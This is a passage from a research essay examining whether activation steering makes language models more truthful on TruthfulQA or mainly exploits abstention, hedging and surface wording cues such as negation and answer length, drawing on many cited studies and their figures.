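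Steering lowered the share of Llama2-7B's answers that were both true and informative from 56.7% to 50.9%. True answers rose from 93.7% to 95.7%, but informative ones fell from 63.0% to 54.9%. Wang and colleagues describe this as a rise in refusals, but their breakdown shows that refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of all answers, while other uninformative answers rose from 0.5% to 14.5%. Someone counting only "I have no comment" replies would therefore have missed the drop in informative answers.

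Gemma2-9B, by contrast, mainly became more willing to answer. The share of its answers that were true barely rose, from 85.3% to 86.1%, but the share that were informative rose from 73.2% to 90.9%, and the share that were both rose from 58.5% to 77.0%. Nearly all of that last increase came from the model answering questions it had previously avoided. False answers didn't become more common, so most of the new answers must have been true. This is some evidence that the model could already have given those answers, unless a simple denial was enough to get them right.

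Wang and colleagues speculate that truthful answers come in several kinds, including confident assertions, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single vector tends to push a model toward whichever kind it produces most fluently. This would explain why the same method has opposite effects on different models.

Steering can produce many more true answers without making answers less informative. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, measure how far each layer's activation already lies along the mean-difference direction, then adjust the push to bring it to a target, allowing for how later layers will pass the push on. In Qwen2.5-32B, this raised the share of true answers from 57.0% to 86.8%, while the share of informative answers went from 97.0% to 97.6%, so evasion can't explain the gain. However,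 the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, fell from 82.8% to 75.4%, which is surprising if the method works by releasing knowledge.

### Learning when to abstain

Some steering methods are designed to abstain on some questions. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes LITO, which steers a model at five strengths to get five answers to each question. A separately trained classifier uses the activations for all five to predict which answers are accurate. Of the answers predicted to be accurate, LITO gives the one in which the model has most confidence. If there are none, it replies "I have no comment".

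Fatahi Bayat and colleagues score performance by the geometric mean of truthfulness and accuracy. They count an answer as truthful if it is accurate or is "I have no comment". On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, LITO raised Llama2-Chat-7B's score from 29.2 to 38.8, while ordinary steering at its best strength reached 31.7. LITO also raised the score of GPT2-large, a very weak model, from 12.2 to 27.2.

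Abstaining more often can raise a model's combined score without making it more accurate. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 questions correctly and never abstains, so that its truthfulness, accuracy and combined score are all 10%. If it abstains on 80 of the 90 questions it gets wrong, its truthfulness rises to 90% and its accuracy stays at 10%. The combined score is then $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}$, or 30%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute the gains of the GPT-2 models to a notable rise in truthfulness while accuracy held steady, so GPT2-large had not become twice as knowledgeable. In some other cases, LITO raised truthfulness but slightly lowered accuracy.

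Abstaining on the right questions requires information about which answers are wrong. Some of that information comes from the model's activations, but the classifier also learned from up to 3,000 training questions per dataset. Recognising that an answer is wrong also isn't the same as knowing the right one.

### How automatic judges treat hedged answers

If steering makes a model hedge more, the effect on its score depends on the judge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content, then asked language models to grade the answers against a reference.

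Human judges based their decisions on content, but the model judges marked hedged answers down. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form, but only 47.8% of the same answers with a hedge. It also rejected more incorrect answers when they were hedged (87.2%, up from 46.8%), because it was rejecting hedged answers in general. Hedging affected larger judges less. Llama-3-70B accepted 94.8% of the plain correct answers and 91.8% of the hedged ones.

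With judges like these, hedging would lower a steered model's score. But the experiment didn't include the standard TruthfulQA judges, which are models fine-tuned for the purpose. Lin and colleagues trained the first one on about 22,000 answers, labelled under rules that count expressing uncertainty as truthful, so it could be biased in favour of hedging. The hedges are also different, because "I'm not sure, but" leaves the claim unchanged, while the "may" in steered LLaMA's answer about stepping on cracks weakens it.

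The fine-tuned judge's errors seem to depend on how a model has learned to write. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers from TruthfulQA and tested it on 164 other questions. The judge rated 39.0% of its answers true before the fine-tuning and 74.4% after it. When the researchers marked the answers themselves, the figures were 31.7% and 58.0%. The judge had therefore overestimated truthfulness by 7 points before the fine-tuning and 16 points after it, and marking by hand removed about a quarter of the apparent gain. The judge also overestimated by 16 points after fine-tuning on an unrelated set of questions and answers, so the larger error wasn't specific to training on true answers. With so few questions, these gaps are uncertain by several points, but they suggest that researchers should check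 steered answers by hand for every model, as Li and colleagues did for LLaMA-7B.

### Taking style out of the truth vector

Another approach is to remove style from the vector and see what is left, as Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) do for literary style in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*. They did this because steering a model to write like Shakespeare also made its answers less true. In Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, they found that the style and truth directions were more closely aligned in attention heads sensitive to both than in other heads.

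For those shared heads, they collect the activation differences between true and false answers in a matrix $\Delta_t$. They then remove everything that lies along the main directions of style, which are the columns of $V_s$:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_t = \Delta_t\,(I - V_s V_s^\top)$$

A truth vector built from $\tilde{\Delta}_t$ is at right angles to the style directions, so it can't raise truthfulness by changing the style those directions represent. In a test with the style of a classical Chinese novel, 50.0% of answers were both true and informative with this separation and 31.9% without it.

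This shows that truth and literary style are at least partly separable. It is weaker evidence that the stripped vector brings out knowledge, because the model was also being steered towards an archaic style, and the vector may only have offset the damage from that style steering. When Shen and colleagues turned the style steering off, strengthening the truth steering left the share of true and informative answers roughly unchanged. The style in this experiment was also Shakespearean English, whereas the concern on TruthfulQA is hedging and denial.

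### What if a few examples do as much?

Prompting can also change a model's manner, without access to its activations. In the 5% experiment, prompting LLaMA-7B with worked examples beat steering on the combined score for truth and informativeness (49.5% against 43.5%), although the two methods raised the share of true answers almost equally, to 49.5% and 49.1%. Prompting scored higher because essentially all its answers were informative. Fine-tuning on the same 5% of the data did worst. It raised the share of true answers to 47.1%, but only about 77% of its answers were informative, and multiple-choice accuracy fell slightly.

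Adding steering to the worked examples raised the combined score from 49.5% to only 51.4% and left multiple-choice accuracy at 32.5%. If steering reached knowledge that ordinary prompting couldn't, one would expect it to add more.

The comparison isn't in itself evidence against stored knowledge. Neither a handful of examples nor a fixed vector can contain the answers to hundreds of other questions, so prompting may be bringing out the same facts as steering. But examples can also teach the model to deny popular claims, or show it what a good answer sounds like. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that have seen no examples from it, and they suspected that scores with examples would overstate how truthful a model is on real tasks. The same concern applies to a vector computed from the benchmark's own answers.

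The comparison does undermine the idea that a model contains hidden facts that only an intervention on its activations can extract. At least for LLaMA-7B on this benchmark, a well-chosen prompt worked better than the intervention.

### Selecting a careful speaker

Examples and vectors may have such similar effects because both change the kind of writer the model imitates. Joshi and colleagues propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and that writers who tend to be truthful share recognisable features, such as a formal style, which together form a "truthful persona". On this view, the model infers from the prompt what kind of writer produced it and continues accordingly, and a steering vector makes the model answer as a more careful writer would.

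Some of their evidence comes from the language model Alpaca. A probe that read only the question, before the model had written anything, could predict to some extent whether the answer would be true, with an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines a classifier's precision and recall.) Fine-tuning on true answers also made the model more truthful on unrelated categories of question left out of the training data, and training on a fifth of TruthfulQA worked as well as training on four fifths. Fine-tuning on false answers cut the share of true answers to other questions from 39.0% to 9.8%. Fine-tuning could be spreading a persona, but it could also be spreading a simpler habit such as denial.

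Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a mathematical version of a similar idea. Let $c$ be one kind of speaker, $c'$ the alternative and $x$ the prompt. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, or how strongly the model leans towards one speaker before it reads the prompt. The second is the evidence from the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes the prior by the same amount for every prompt, while examples add evidence. The two effects add up on this scale.

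Suppose the odds that a model answers as a careful speaker start at 1 to 4, or 20%, and a set of examples multiplies them by 16. They become 4 to 1, or 80%. Adding a steering vector of the same strength multiplies them by 16 again, to 64 to 1, but this raises the probability only to about 98%. Whichever method is applied second raises the probability much less than the first. Any remaining false answers would be mistakes that the model's version of a careful speaker also makes.

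Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, using up to 128 examples and a range of steering strengths. Its predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. They did not test truthfulness, so applying the formula to TruthfulQA is an extrapolation, but the formula fits the small benefit of adding steering to worked examples.

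Whether the persona account conflicts with preserved knowledge depends on what the model has learned about careful speakers. It may have learned what they say about particular subjects, for instance that they call the belief about mirrors a superstition. In that case the fact was stored in the model, and the vector brought it out. Joshi and colleagues showed how this could work by training small models on equations written by imaginary agents. Each operator had two meanings, one labelled true and the other false. Some agents mostly used the true meanings and others mostly used the false ones. Whichever kind of agent the model was imitating, probes could read both answers from its last layer, the true one with at least 92% accuracy and the false one with at least 79%. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation stayed below 48%. The model had apparently computed both answers and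 then produced the one that fit the agent.

The researchers had picked the "true" meaning of each operator at random, so nothing in the model's training could have shown that this meaning was correct, only that one group of agents tended to use it. The model had learned what each group would say, much as a novelist can know what both an astrologer and an astronomer would say about a birth date. This is preserved knowledge only in the weak sense that the information was stored. It gives no reason to think that the model believed the true answer while giving the false one.

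The model may instead have learned only how careful people talk. They hedge, deny rumours and admit ignorance, and a model could give more true answers by imitating them, even on a subject it knew nothing about. The persona account would then be a real alternative to the explanation that the model already knew the answer.

Testing a model on errors that careful people make would help show whether a steering vector selects a persona or acts on the model's representation of truth. For example, school textbooks long printed an incorrect map of the tongue with separate zones for sweet, sour, salty and bitter. A vector that selects a careful, formal speaker could make the model more likely to repeat this error, while a vector that acts on its representation of truth should make it less likely to, if the model has learned that the map is wrong.

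## How much of a truthfulness gain can come from the benchmark?

A model could do well on TruthfulQA without knowing anything about the subjects of its questions if it could recognise true answers by surface cues. These are features of wording, such as an answer's length or an opening "No", that correlate with its truth label. A steering vector computed from some of the benchmark's answers can encode these cues and so raise the model's score on the rest.

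### Picking the answer with the question hidden

In TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice format, each question has one correct option and usually several incorrect ones. One question asks whether people can turn water into wine. Three options say yes: one credits miracles, one credits Jesus, and one just says that it is possible. The fourth says no. If the miracle option or the Jesus option were correct, the plain "yes" would be correct too. Only one option can be correct, so the answer must be the plain "yes" or the "no". The "no" also stands out because the other three options all say yes. Someone who had no view on miracles and had never seen the question could choose "no" for these reasons alone.

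In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, then at Google DeepMind, examined 256 of the questions for these two weaknesses. Random guessing would score 22.4%. Eliminating options that imply one another and then choosing the odd one out could score 79.6% in theory, although they later noted that a labelling mistake makes this a slight overestimate. When they had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply both tricks with the question hidden, it scored 66.6%. GPT-4 had scored 60% at its release with the questions visible. Some of Gemini's score may have come from knowledge, since it could recognise certain options as true without seeing the question.

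Many of TruthfulQA's reference answers are paraphrases of each other, included to help judges mark written answers. The paraphrases became a weakness only when they were used as competing multiple-choice options. A new version, released in response, has two options per question. The incorrect option expresses the misconception and matches the correct one in length and format where possible.

They also argued that models probably did not use the tricks when tested zero-shot (without examples from the benchmark). If the extra options had helped, capable models should have scored higher with more of them, but nearly all scored higher with two. However, guessing alone scores 50% with two options, which weakens this evidence.

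In the original steering experiment, Li and colleagues calculated the probability of each option separately, given the question. The model never received the options together, so it couldn't have used these particular tricks, which rely on finding the odd one out. Cues within a single answer could still have affected that answer's score.

### Why fitting to the labels is different

A vector computed from a benchmark's labels can exploit the benchmark's quirks, because the calculation keeps whatever separates the true answers from the false ones, including their wording. A model tested zero-shot hasn't been fitted to those labels, so it has no particular tendency to use the quirks.

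Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much fitting to a benchmark can raise a score. They gave Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. It picked the correct option 23% of the time when prompted and 41% of the time after fine-tuning on the options. On the new two-option TruthfulQA, they fine-tuned the model on the answer options from half of the items and tested it on those from the other half. It scored 83% without seeing any of the questions.

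Only part of that 83% comes from wording. A true TruthfulQA answer is often a complete sentence, such as "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system", which a model can recognise as true without seeing the question. Fine-tuning is also a much more flexible way to learn cues than taking the difference between two averages.

Kurzeja and Turner ran into the same problem in a steering project at Google DeepMind. They used gradient descent to train vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, and the best vector raised the score of an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 16 percentage points. A vector trained for a single step on one question raised the score by 10.5 points, but it lowered scores on Natural Questions by 0.7 points and on MMLU by 1.0. If it had made the model more willing to use its knowledge, the Natural Questions score should have risen too. Kurzeja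 and Turner concluded that TruthfulQA "might not be measuring truthfulness".

A labelling error made the steering vector appear to transfer to HaluEval, a benchmark of true and hallucinated answers. One score rose from 25% to 56%, but the error had reversed the correct answers. With the labels corrected, the vector had apparently made the model worse.

### Six features of wording

Pairing each true answer with a single false one removed the tricks that depend on comparing several options, but not the cues within each answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tried to tell true answers from false ones in the two-option version using six features:

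- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

A linear classifier given only these features, without the question, labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In every split, Namjoo and colleagues kept both answers to a question together in either the training or the test data, so the classifier could not have gained from training on one answer and being tested on the other.

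Most of the signal comes from negation. Without the two negation features, accuracy falls to 58.2%. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the 790 true answers and in none of the false ones.

Of the true answers, 25% open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Consider a rule that always picks the answer with a negative opening, and guesses when both answers or neither have one. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which both do. The rule picks correctly in the $0.25 - b$ of pairs where only the true answer opens with a negation, picks wrongly in the $0.06 - b$ where only the false one does, and gets half of the rest right:

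$$(0.25 - b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - (0.25 - b) - (0.06 - b)\big] = 0.595$$

$b$ cancels out, so the rule scores 59.5% whether or not the two openings are independent. Checking only for an opening such as "No" or "Nothing" therefore scores 9.5 percentage points higher than guessing.

Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the right response to a misconception is often a denial, so the cue isn't a sign of careless writing and is hard to remove by rewording the answers.

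The result also helps explain why the best probe on LLaMA-7B reached 83.3% accuracy, which was surprisingly high if probes struggle with errors that draw on strong associations. A probe could have achieved much of that accuracy from wording alone. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues used all the reference answers, not just one pair per question. Probes on TruthfulQA may also use more than the answer. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* reports that the answer alone separates true from false much less well on TruthfulQA than on several other datasets, and that adding the question gives modest but consistent improvements.

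### Could denial account for the headline gain?

Steering raised Alpaca's share of true written answers by 34 points, and these counts allow a rough estimate of how much of that gain a habit of denial could explain. Suppose the unsteered model's overall rate of false answers, 67%, also holds for the 25% of questions whose true reference answer opens with a negation. If steering turned all of those false answers into correct denials and changed nothing else, it would add about 17 points (25% × 67%), or half of the gain.

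Other true answers contain a negation later in the sentence. At most 390 of the 790 true answers (49%) contain a negation word, based on the sum of Namjoo and colleagues' counts for each word. Correct denials on all the questions with such answers would add about 33 points, nearly the whole gain.

These figures assume that the model gives denials only where they are true. A model that denied everything would lose points on other questions, and a denial doesn't answer "Who?" or "Where?". But a denial can also be accepted where the reference answer is positive. For instance, "Nothing happens" would probably pass as an answer to the mirror question. So a habit of denial could produce much of the headline gain on TruthfulQA, although that doesn't mean it did. The multiple-choice gains of 3 to 6 points, from vectors found on half of the questions, are smaller than the negation rule's 9.5-point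 gain over guessing.

Li and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which categories of question improved most, which counts against denial as the main explanation. When Namjoo and colleagues filtered out the pairs that most reinforced the surface cues, they removed 16 of the 22 pairs about superstitions and 9 of the 10 about politics, but none of the 11 that depend on where the speaker is. If steering worked mainly through these cues, the gains should be larger for superstitions and politics than for categories that lost few pairs. Researchers could check this by comparing the gain in each category with the strength of its cues.

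### Balanced and reversed cues

To build a cleaner benchmark, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the cues, refitting their classifier each time. They then restored any pairs that didn't make the cues too useful again. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the six features give an accuracy of only 52.2%. The rankings of 14 models on the smaller and full sets have a correlation of 0.915, which is towards the low end of the range for random subsets of that size. The cues therefore seem to have had little effect on how unsteered models compare with one another.

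They also wrote 131 new questions with the cues reversed. The true answers are short, positive statements, and the false answers are longer, open with a negation and contain a hedge. For example, the true answer about juice cleanses is that healthy organs remove toxins without a special diet, while the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". Another 131 questions, on neutral topics, have answers written without regard to these cues.

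Namjoo and colleagues then trained classifiers on the activations of several models, using either all of TruthfulQA or the cleaned set. Here are the results for four of the models and for the six wording features alone. Guessing would score 50%.

| Classifier reads | Reversed cues, trained on all pairs | Reversed cues, trained on cleaned set | Natural wording, trained on all pairs | Natural wording, trained on cleaned set |
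|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 63.4% |
| Six wording features | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

The Llama classifier preferred the false answer in nearly three quarters of the reversed pairs. Much of what it had learned from TruthfulQA as "truth" was writing style. Training on the cleaned set helped, but training on a random set of 476 pairs didn't, so the improvement came from removing the cues rather than from the smaller size. Five of the nine models tested improved significantly.

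Awkward wording may explain some of the poor scores. A false answer that opens with a negation but still asserts a myth often has to be phrased oddly, for example by saying that nothing rivals carrots for sharpening night vision. An automatic check also flagged 40 of the answers as drifting from the original claim, though the researchers confirmed every pair's truth label against sources.

The classifiers also differ from steering vectors. Most of them, including the four in the table, use an average over all the tokens at the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues steered selected attention heads. But a mean-difference direction keeps even unreliable differences, so it may be more sensitive to wording than a trained classifier.

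### Length cues in other datasets

Truthfulness vectors from other datasets can have the same problem with answer length. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. Turner and Kurzeja found that labelling every answer of more than 27 characters as hallucinated would be right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 62.6% of the time when it judged the content. They also found that the shorter answer was correct for 65% of the questions in a dataset that other researchers had made specifically for building hallucination steering vectors.

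In TruthfulQA, true answers are slightly longer than false ones, averaging 9.4 words against 8.6. A vector that had picked up a bias toward short answers from HaluEval would therefore push the wrong way on TruthfulQA. This makes transfer between the two benchmarks a harder test than transfer between benchmarks with the same cues, but a failure can be misleading. The vector might contain a real truth component whose benefit is hidden by the length bias.

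Steering datasets for other traits have length cues too. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a set of replies written to range from cold to warm, in which the warmest reply is longer than the coldest 79.5% of the time. It proposes an audit of the answers alone as an entry test for steering datasets. The audit needs only the text and a small classifier, and researchers could run it before they compute a vector.

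### Do the gains carry over to other benchmarks?

If a vector had learned only TruthfulQA's quirks, it should do little for questions from elsewhere. Li and colleagues took the vector and settings they had found on TruthfulQA and applied them unchanged to three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Options per question | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2 | 46.6% | 51.3% |
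| TriviaQA | 2 | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 4 | 35.7% | 40.2% |

A preference for denial can't easily explain the gains on the two trivia sets, because their answers are mostly names, dates and short phrases. These gains are the best evidence that the vector does more than exploit TruthfulQA's most obvious cue.

However, neither trivia set comes with false answers, so Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write the most plausible-sounding one for each question. The true and false options therefore come from different sources and may differ in length, detail or phrasing. Results from Chandak and colleagues suggest that such differences could help a model pick the true answer. With the question hidden, their fine-tuned model scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. It scored 61% on a version of MMLU whose questions and options a language model had generated. No one seems to have audited the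 GPT-4 options.

On Natural Questions, unsteered LLaMA-7B scored 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. If the test used all 3,610 questions in the set, that is about four standard errors below 50%, too far to be bad luck. The model must have tended to prefer the false answers written by GPT-4, perhaps because they were written to sound plausible. With steering, it scored 51.3%, less than two standard errors above 50%. The steering vector could have raised the score by weakening the preference for GPT-4's answers, without helping the model tell true from false.

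The TriviaQA result is more persuasive. LLaMA-7B already picked the true answer to most questions there, and steering removed about a seventh of its remaining errors. MMLU's options were written by people, so differences between human and machine wording aren't a concern, but the steered score is close to the 39% that a classifier reached without seeing the questions. The comparison is rough because that classifier was a newer model trained on the options. Li and colleagues reported no random-direction control for any of the three benchmarks, so some of the improvement might come from changing the model's activations in any direction, rather than from the direction they chose.

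A separate group, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), used the two-option TruthfulQA in *Truth Neurons* to find units that contributed more to choosing true answers than false ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting 37 of these units to zero lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 62.2% to 43.3%, while setting 37 random units to zero made no difference. Zeroing the units found on TruthfulQA also lowered scores on other benchmarks. That wider drop is hard to explain if the units only detected TruthfulQA's wording, but the model might need them for multiple-choice questions in general.

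Results are less encouraging for newer chat models. Sun (2026) tested Inference-Time Intervention on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. At the best of three steering strengths, 56% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 59% without steering. The test used only 100 questions, so this difference could be chance. The highest strength tested was also only a third of the strength that Li and colleagues chose.

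Sun also trained an adapter, a small network that adjusts the model's next-word probabilities. It gained 7.5 points when its training data included about 27% of the benchmark's questions, but only 1.0 when it was trained on HaluEval. Training it on 100 TruthfulQA questions that were not in the test also gained only 1.0, which suggests that the larger gain came more from memorised questions than from shared cues. However, a separate comparison by Sun shows a loss of 1.5 points at the same 27% overlap.

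### The test that would separate the explanations

We can test whether a vector exploits surface cues by steering a model on questions where the cues are balanced, and then on questions where they are reversed. If steering makes better use of the model's knowledge, accuracy should rise on both sets. If it exploits wording, the gain should disappear when the cues are balanced and become a loss when they are reversed, because reversing the cues makes the wording term favour the false answer in the toy model with a knowledge term and a wording term.

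A multiple-choice version of the test could use the cleaned TruthfulQA and the 131 reversed questions. Researchers would have to compare each model's steered score with its own unsteered score, because the false answers in the reversed questions are much longer than the true ones, and a model usually assigns longer text a lower total probability. They should also compute the vector from the full, uncleaned benchmark, since the aim is to find out what ordinary truthfulness vectors contain.

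Written answers, where the largest gains occurred, need a different test because the model chooses its own wording. A suitable test would use questions whose true answers sound like myths, such as whether bananas are slightly radioactive.

No one appears to have published either test for a truthfulness steering vector as of early December 2026. An easier, approximate test could use existing results. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict benchmark answers from words and short phrases. They then compared language models' performance on the questions the classifiers got right and the ones they got wrong. Some models did better on the questions the classifiers got right, though the researchers call the evidence inconclusive. Anyone who has steered and unsteered answers to TruthfulQA could divide the questions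 the same way and check whether the gain remains where the wording points to the false answer.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports the closest published experiment, which steered models on questions with two possible answers, coded 0 and 1. Steering along one direction raised the number of truthful answers from 81 to 432 out of 504 when the true answer was 1. When the true answer was 0, every answer was false at both ends of the same range of steering strengths. In another comparison, on Gemma, truthfulness on the two kinds of question moved in opposite directions at all nine strengths that had any effect. A vector that favoured one of the answers would produce this pattern. If the experiment had included only questions whose true answer was 1, the same vector would have looked like a very effective way to make a model truthful.

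## Which wrong answers does steering correct?

Steering studies usually report one score for a whole benchmark before steering and one after. The difference combines answers that steering corrected, answers it made wrong, and questions the model stopped answering. To judge whether steering brings out knowledge the model already had, researchers have to track each question separately and test how well the model could answer it before steering.

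### One net gain, three explanations

Suppose an unsteered model gets 40 of 100 two-option questions right, and steering raises its score to 50. As on TruthfulQA, an abstention counts as true. The ten extra points could arise in very different ways:

| Change after steering | Selective correction | Shuffling | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 11 | 30 | 0 |
| Right to wrong | 1 | 20 | 0 |
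| Wrong to abstention | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Right answers** | **50** | **50** | **40** |
| **Score** | **50** | **50** | **50** |

One would hope to see selective correction if steering brought out knowledge. In shuffling, steering changes half of the answers without regard to truth, so half of the 60 wrong answers become right and half of the 40 right answers become wrong. With abstention, the model gives no new right answers.

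Shuffling can raise a score only under certain conditions. Let $a$ be the unsteered model's accuracy, $k$ the number of options, and $f$ the share of answers that change. If each changed answer lands on one of the other options at random, then on average

$$\text{gain} = f\left(\frac{1-a}{k-1} - a\right)$$

With $a = 0.4$, $f = 0.5$ and two options, accuracy rises by 10 points. With four options it falls by 10 points, because most of the wrong answers that change are replaced by another wrong answer. Shuffling is therefore mainly a concern on two-option tests where the model starts below 50%.

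If steering corrects wrong answers and leaves most right ones unchanged, that doesn't prove the model already knew the answers either. Models tend to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so almost any intervention will change more wrong answers than right ones.

### Steering pushes many questions the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 datasets of two-option questions. Most of the datasets were about a model's personality and behaviour, but one was TruthfulQA. For each question, the researchers measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed as they strengthened the steering vector. In several datasets, strengthening the vector reduced this preference on almost half of the questions.

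Some of this variation came from the form of the answers. Tan and colleagues computed their vectors from data in which the target answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". The models were still easier to steer towards one letter or word than the other, and the favoured one differed between datasets. Balanced training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a truth vector will work equally well whether the true answer is "Yes" or "No".

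*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering shifted the model's preference the wrong way on 29–43% of questions, depending on the type of prompt used to compute the vector. The average shift was still in the right direction for every type of prompt. A shift in preference doesn't always change the answer, so steering spoils fewer answers than these percentages might suggest.

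In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that, on 36 behaviour datasets, steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions. If the difference between true and false answers points one way for superstitions and another for history, a single truth vector could improve answers on one subject and worsen them on the other.

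*Steering When Necessary* (2025) criticises Inference-Time Intervention for applying the same strength to every answer, which can turn right answers wrong, and proposes leaving correct answers alone. This requires detecting mistakes reliably. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), an intervention on school maths problems was applied only when a predictor indicated that the model would fail, but it still turned 14 correct solutions into incorrect ones.

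### Errors despite knowledge and errors of ignorance

If steering brings out knowledge, it should correct more errors on questions whose answers the model knows than on other questions. To test this, researchers have to sort the errors into these two groups without using steering. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues did so in two steps in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024).

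They first collected six answers to each question, one greedy and five sampled, from models with seven to nine billion parameters. If none matched the reference answer, they attributed the error to ignorance. If all six matched, they treated the model as knowing the answer. They left out questions where only some of the answers matched.

They then repeated the known questions with four different prompts, which contained an instruction to be accurate, an imitation of a particular kind of person, a story about a student who only needs to pass a test, or worked examples with wrong answers. They classed wrong answers at this stage as errors despite knowledge. Such errors occurred on 4–24% of known questions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt called for "truthful and meticulously accurate" answers.

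Simhi and colleagues tried to correct the errors by adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for factual and precise answers regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected 9–51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but only 0.8–3.2% of those it made out of ignorance. They attribute the few successes in the second group to mistakes in sorting the errors.

The difference is large, but part of it follows from the definitions. A change of prompt had caused every error that the model made despite knowing the answer, so it isn't surprising that another change corrected some of them. The experiment also didn't use steering.

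In an earlier paper, *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, the same group (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tested steering only on questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly in at least four of five samples. They chose the questions so that worked examples with wrong answers misled the model about half the time. Its accuracy was 49.4% without steering and 57.0% when they steered the output of whole attention layers. Steering the running vector raised accuracy to 62.2% if they intervened only where a classifier detected a likely error, but cut it to 13.9% if they intervened on every question. Because they left out questions the model didn't know, these gains can't show whether steering works only when the model knows the answer.

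### Does steering work better where the model knows the answer?

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, made the missing comparison between errors made despite knowledge and errors made from ignorance. They sorted errors as before, then steered 48 attention heads along the mean-difference direction, much as in Inference-Time Intervention. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of errors made despite knowledge and 5–7% of errors made from ignorance. On Natural Questions, the ranges were 7–23% and 2–7%. Errors made despite knowledge were easier to correct for every model and prompt type.

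Simhi and colleagues take this result as confirmation that they sorted the errors correctly, because they assume that steering can succeed only where the model has the knowledge. Using the same result to prove that assumption would be circular. But they sorted the errors without using steering, so the experiment does show that errors are easier to correct when the model has answered the same question correctly six times out of six.

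This could be because the vector brings out knowledge, or because these errors are easily changed. When two different prompts misled the same model, the questions it got wrong overlapped by only 29–47%. If small changes in wording can create and remove such errors, a push in an arbitrary direction might remove some too, but the steering tables include no random-direction control to test this. Simhi and colleagues also computed a separate vector for each type of error, so both the vector and the questions differ in the comparison.

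Steering's failure to correct an error also doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant information. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a very small model to solve arithmetic puzzles step by step. By the end of a solution, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct. Yet none of the directions they tried, including vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely, consistently improved the model's reasoning.

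### What the percentages mean for a whole dataset

In the *HACK* experiments, the groups of right and wrong answers were of roughly equal size. In the full set of questions, right answers are far more common than errors despite knowledge. Applying the reported rates to the full TriviaQA counts, for prompts that asked for accuracy, gives these estimates:

| Model | Errors despite knowledge | Corrected by steering | Right answers | Spoiled by steering |
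|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 639 | 126 | 15,458 | 161 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 842 | 141 | 14,987 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 765 | 137 | 14,728 | 225 |

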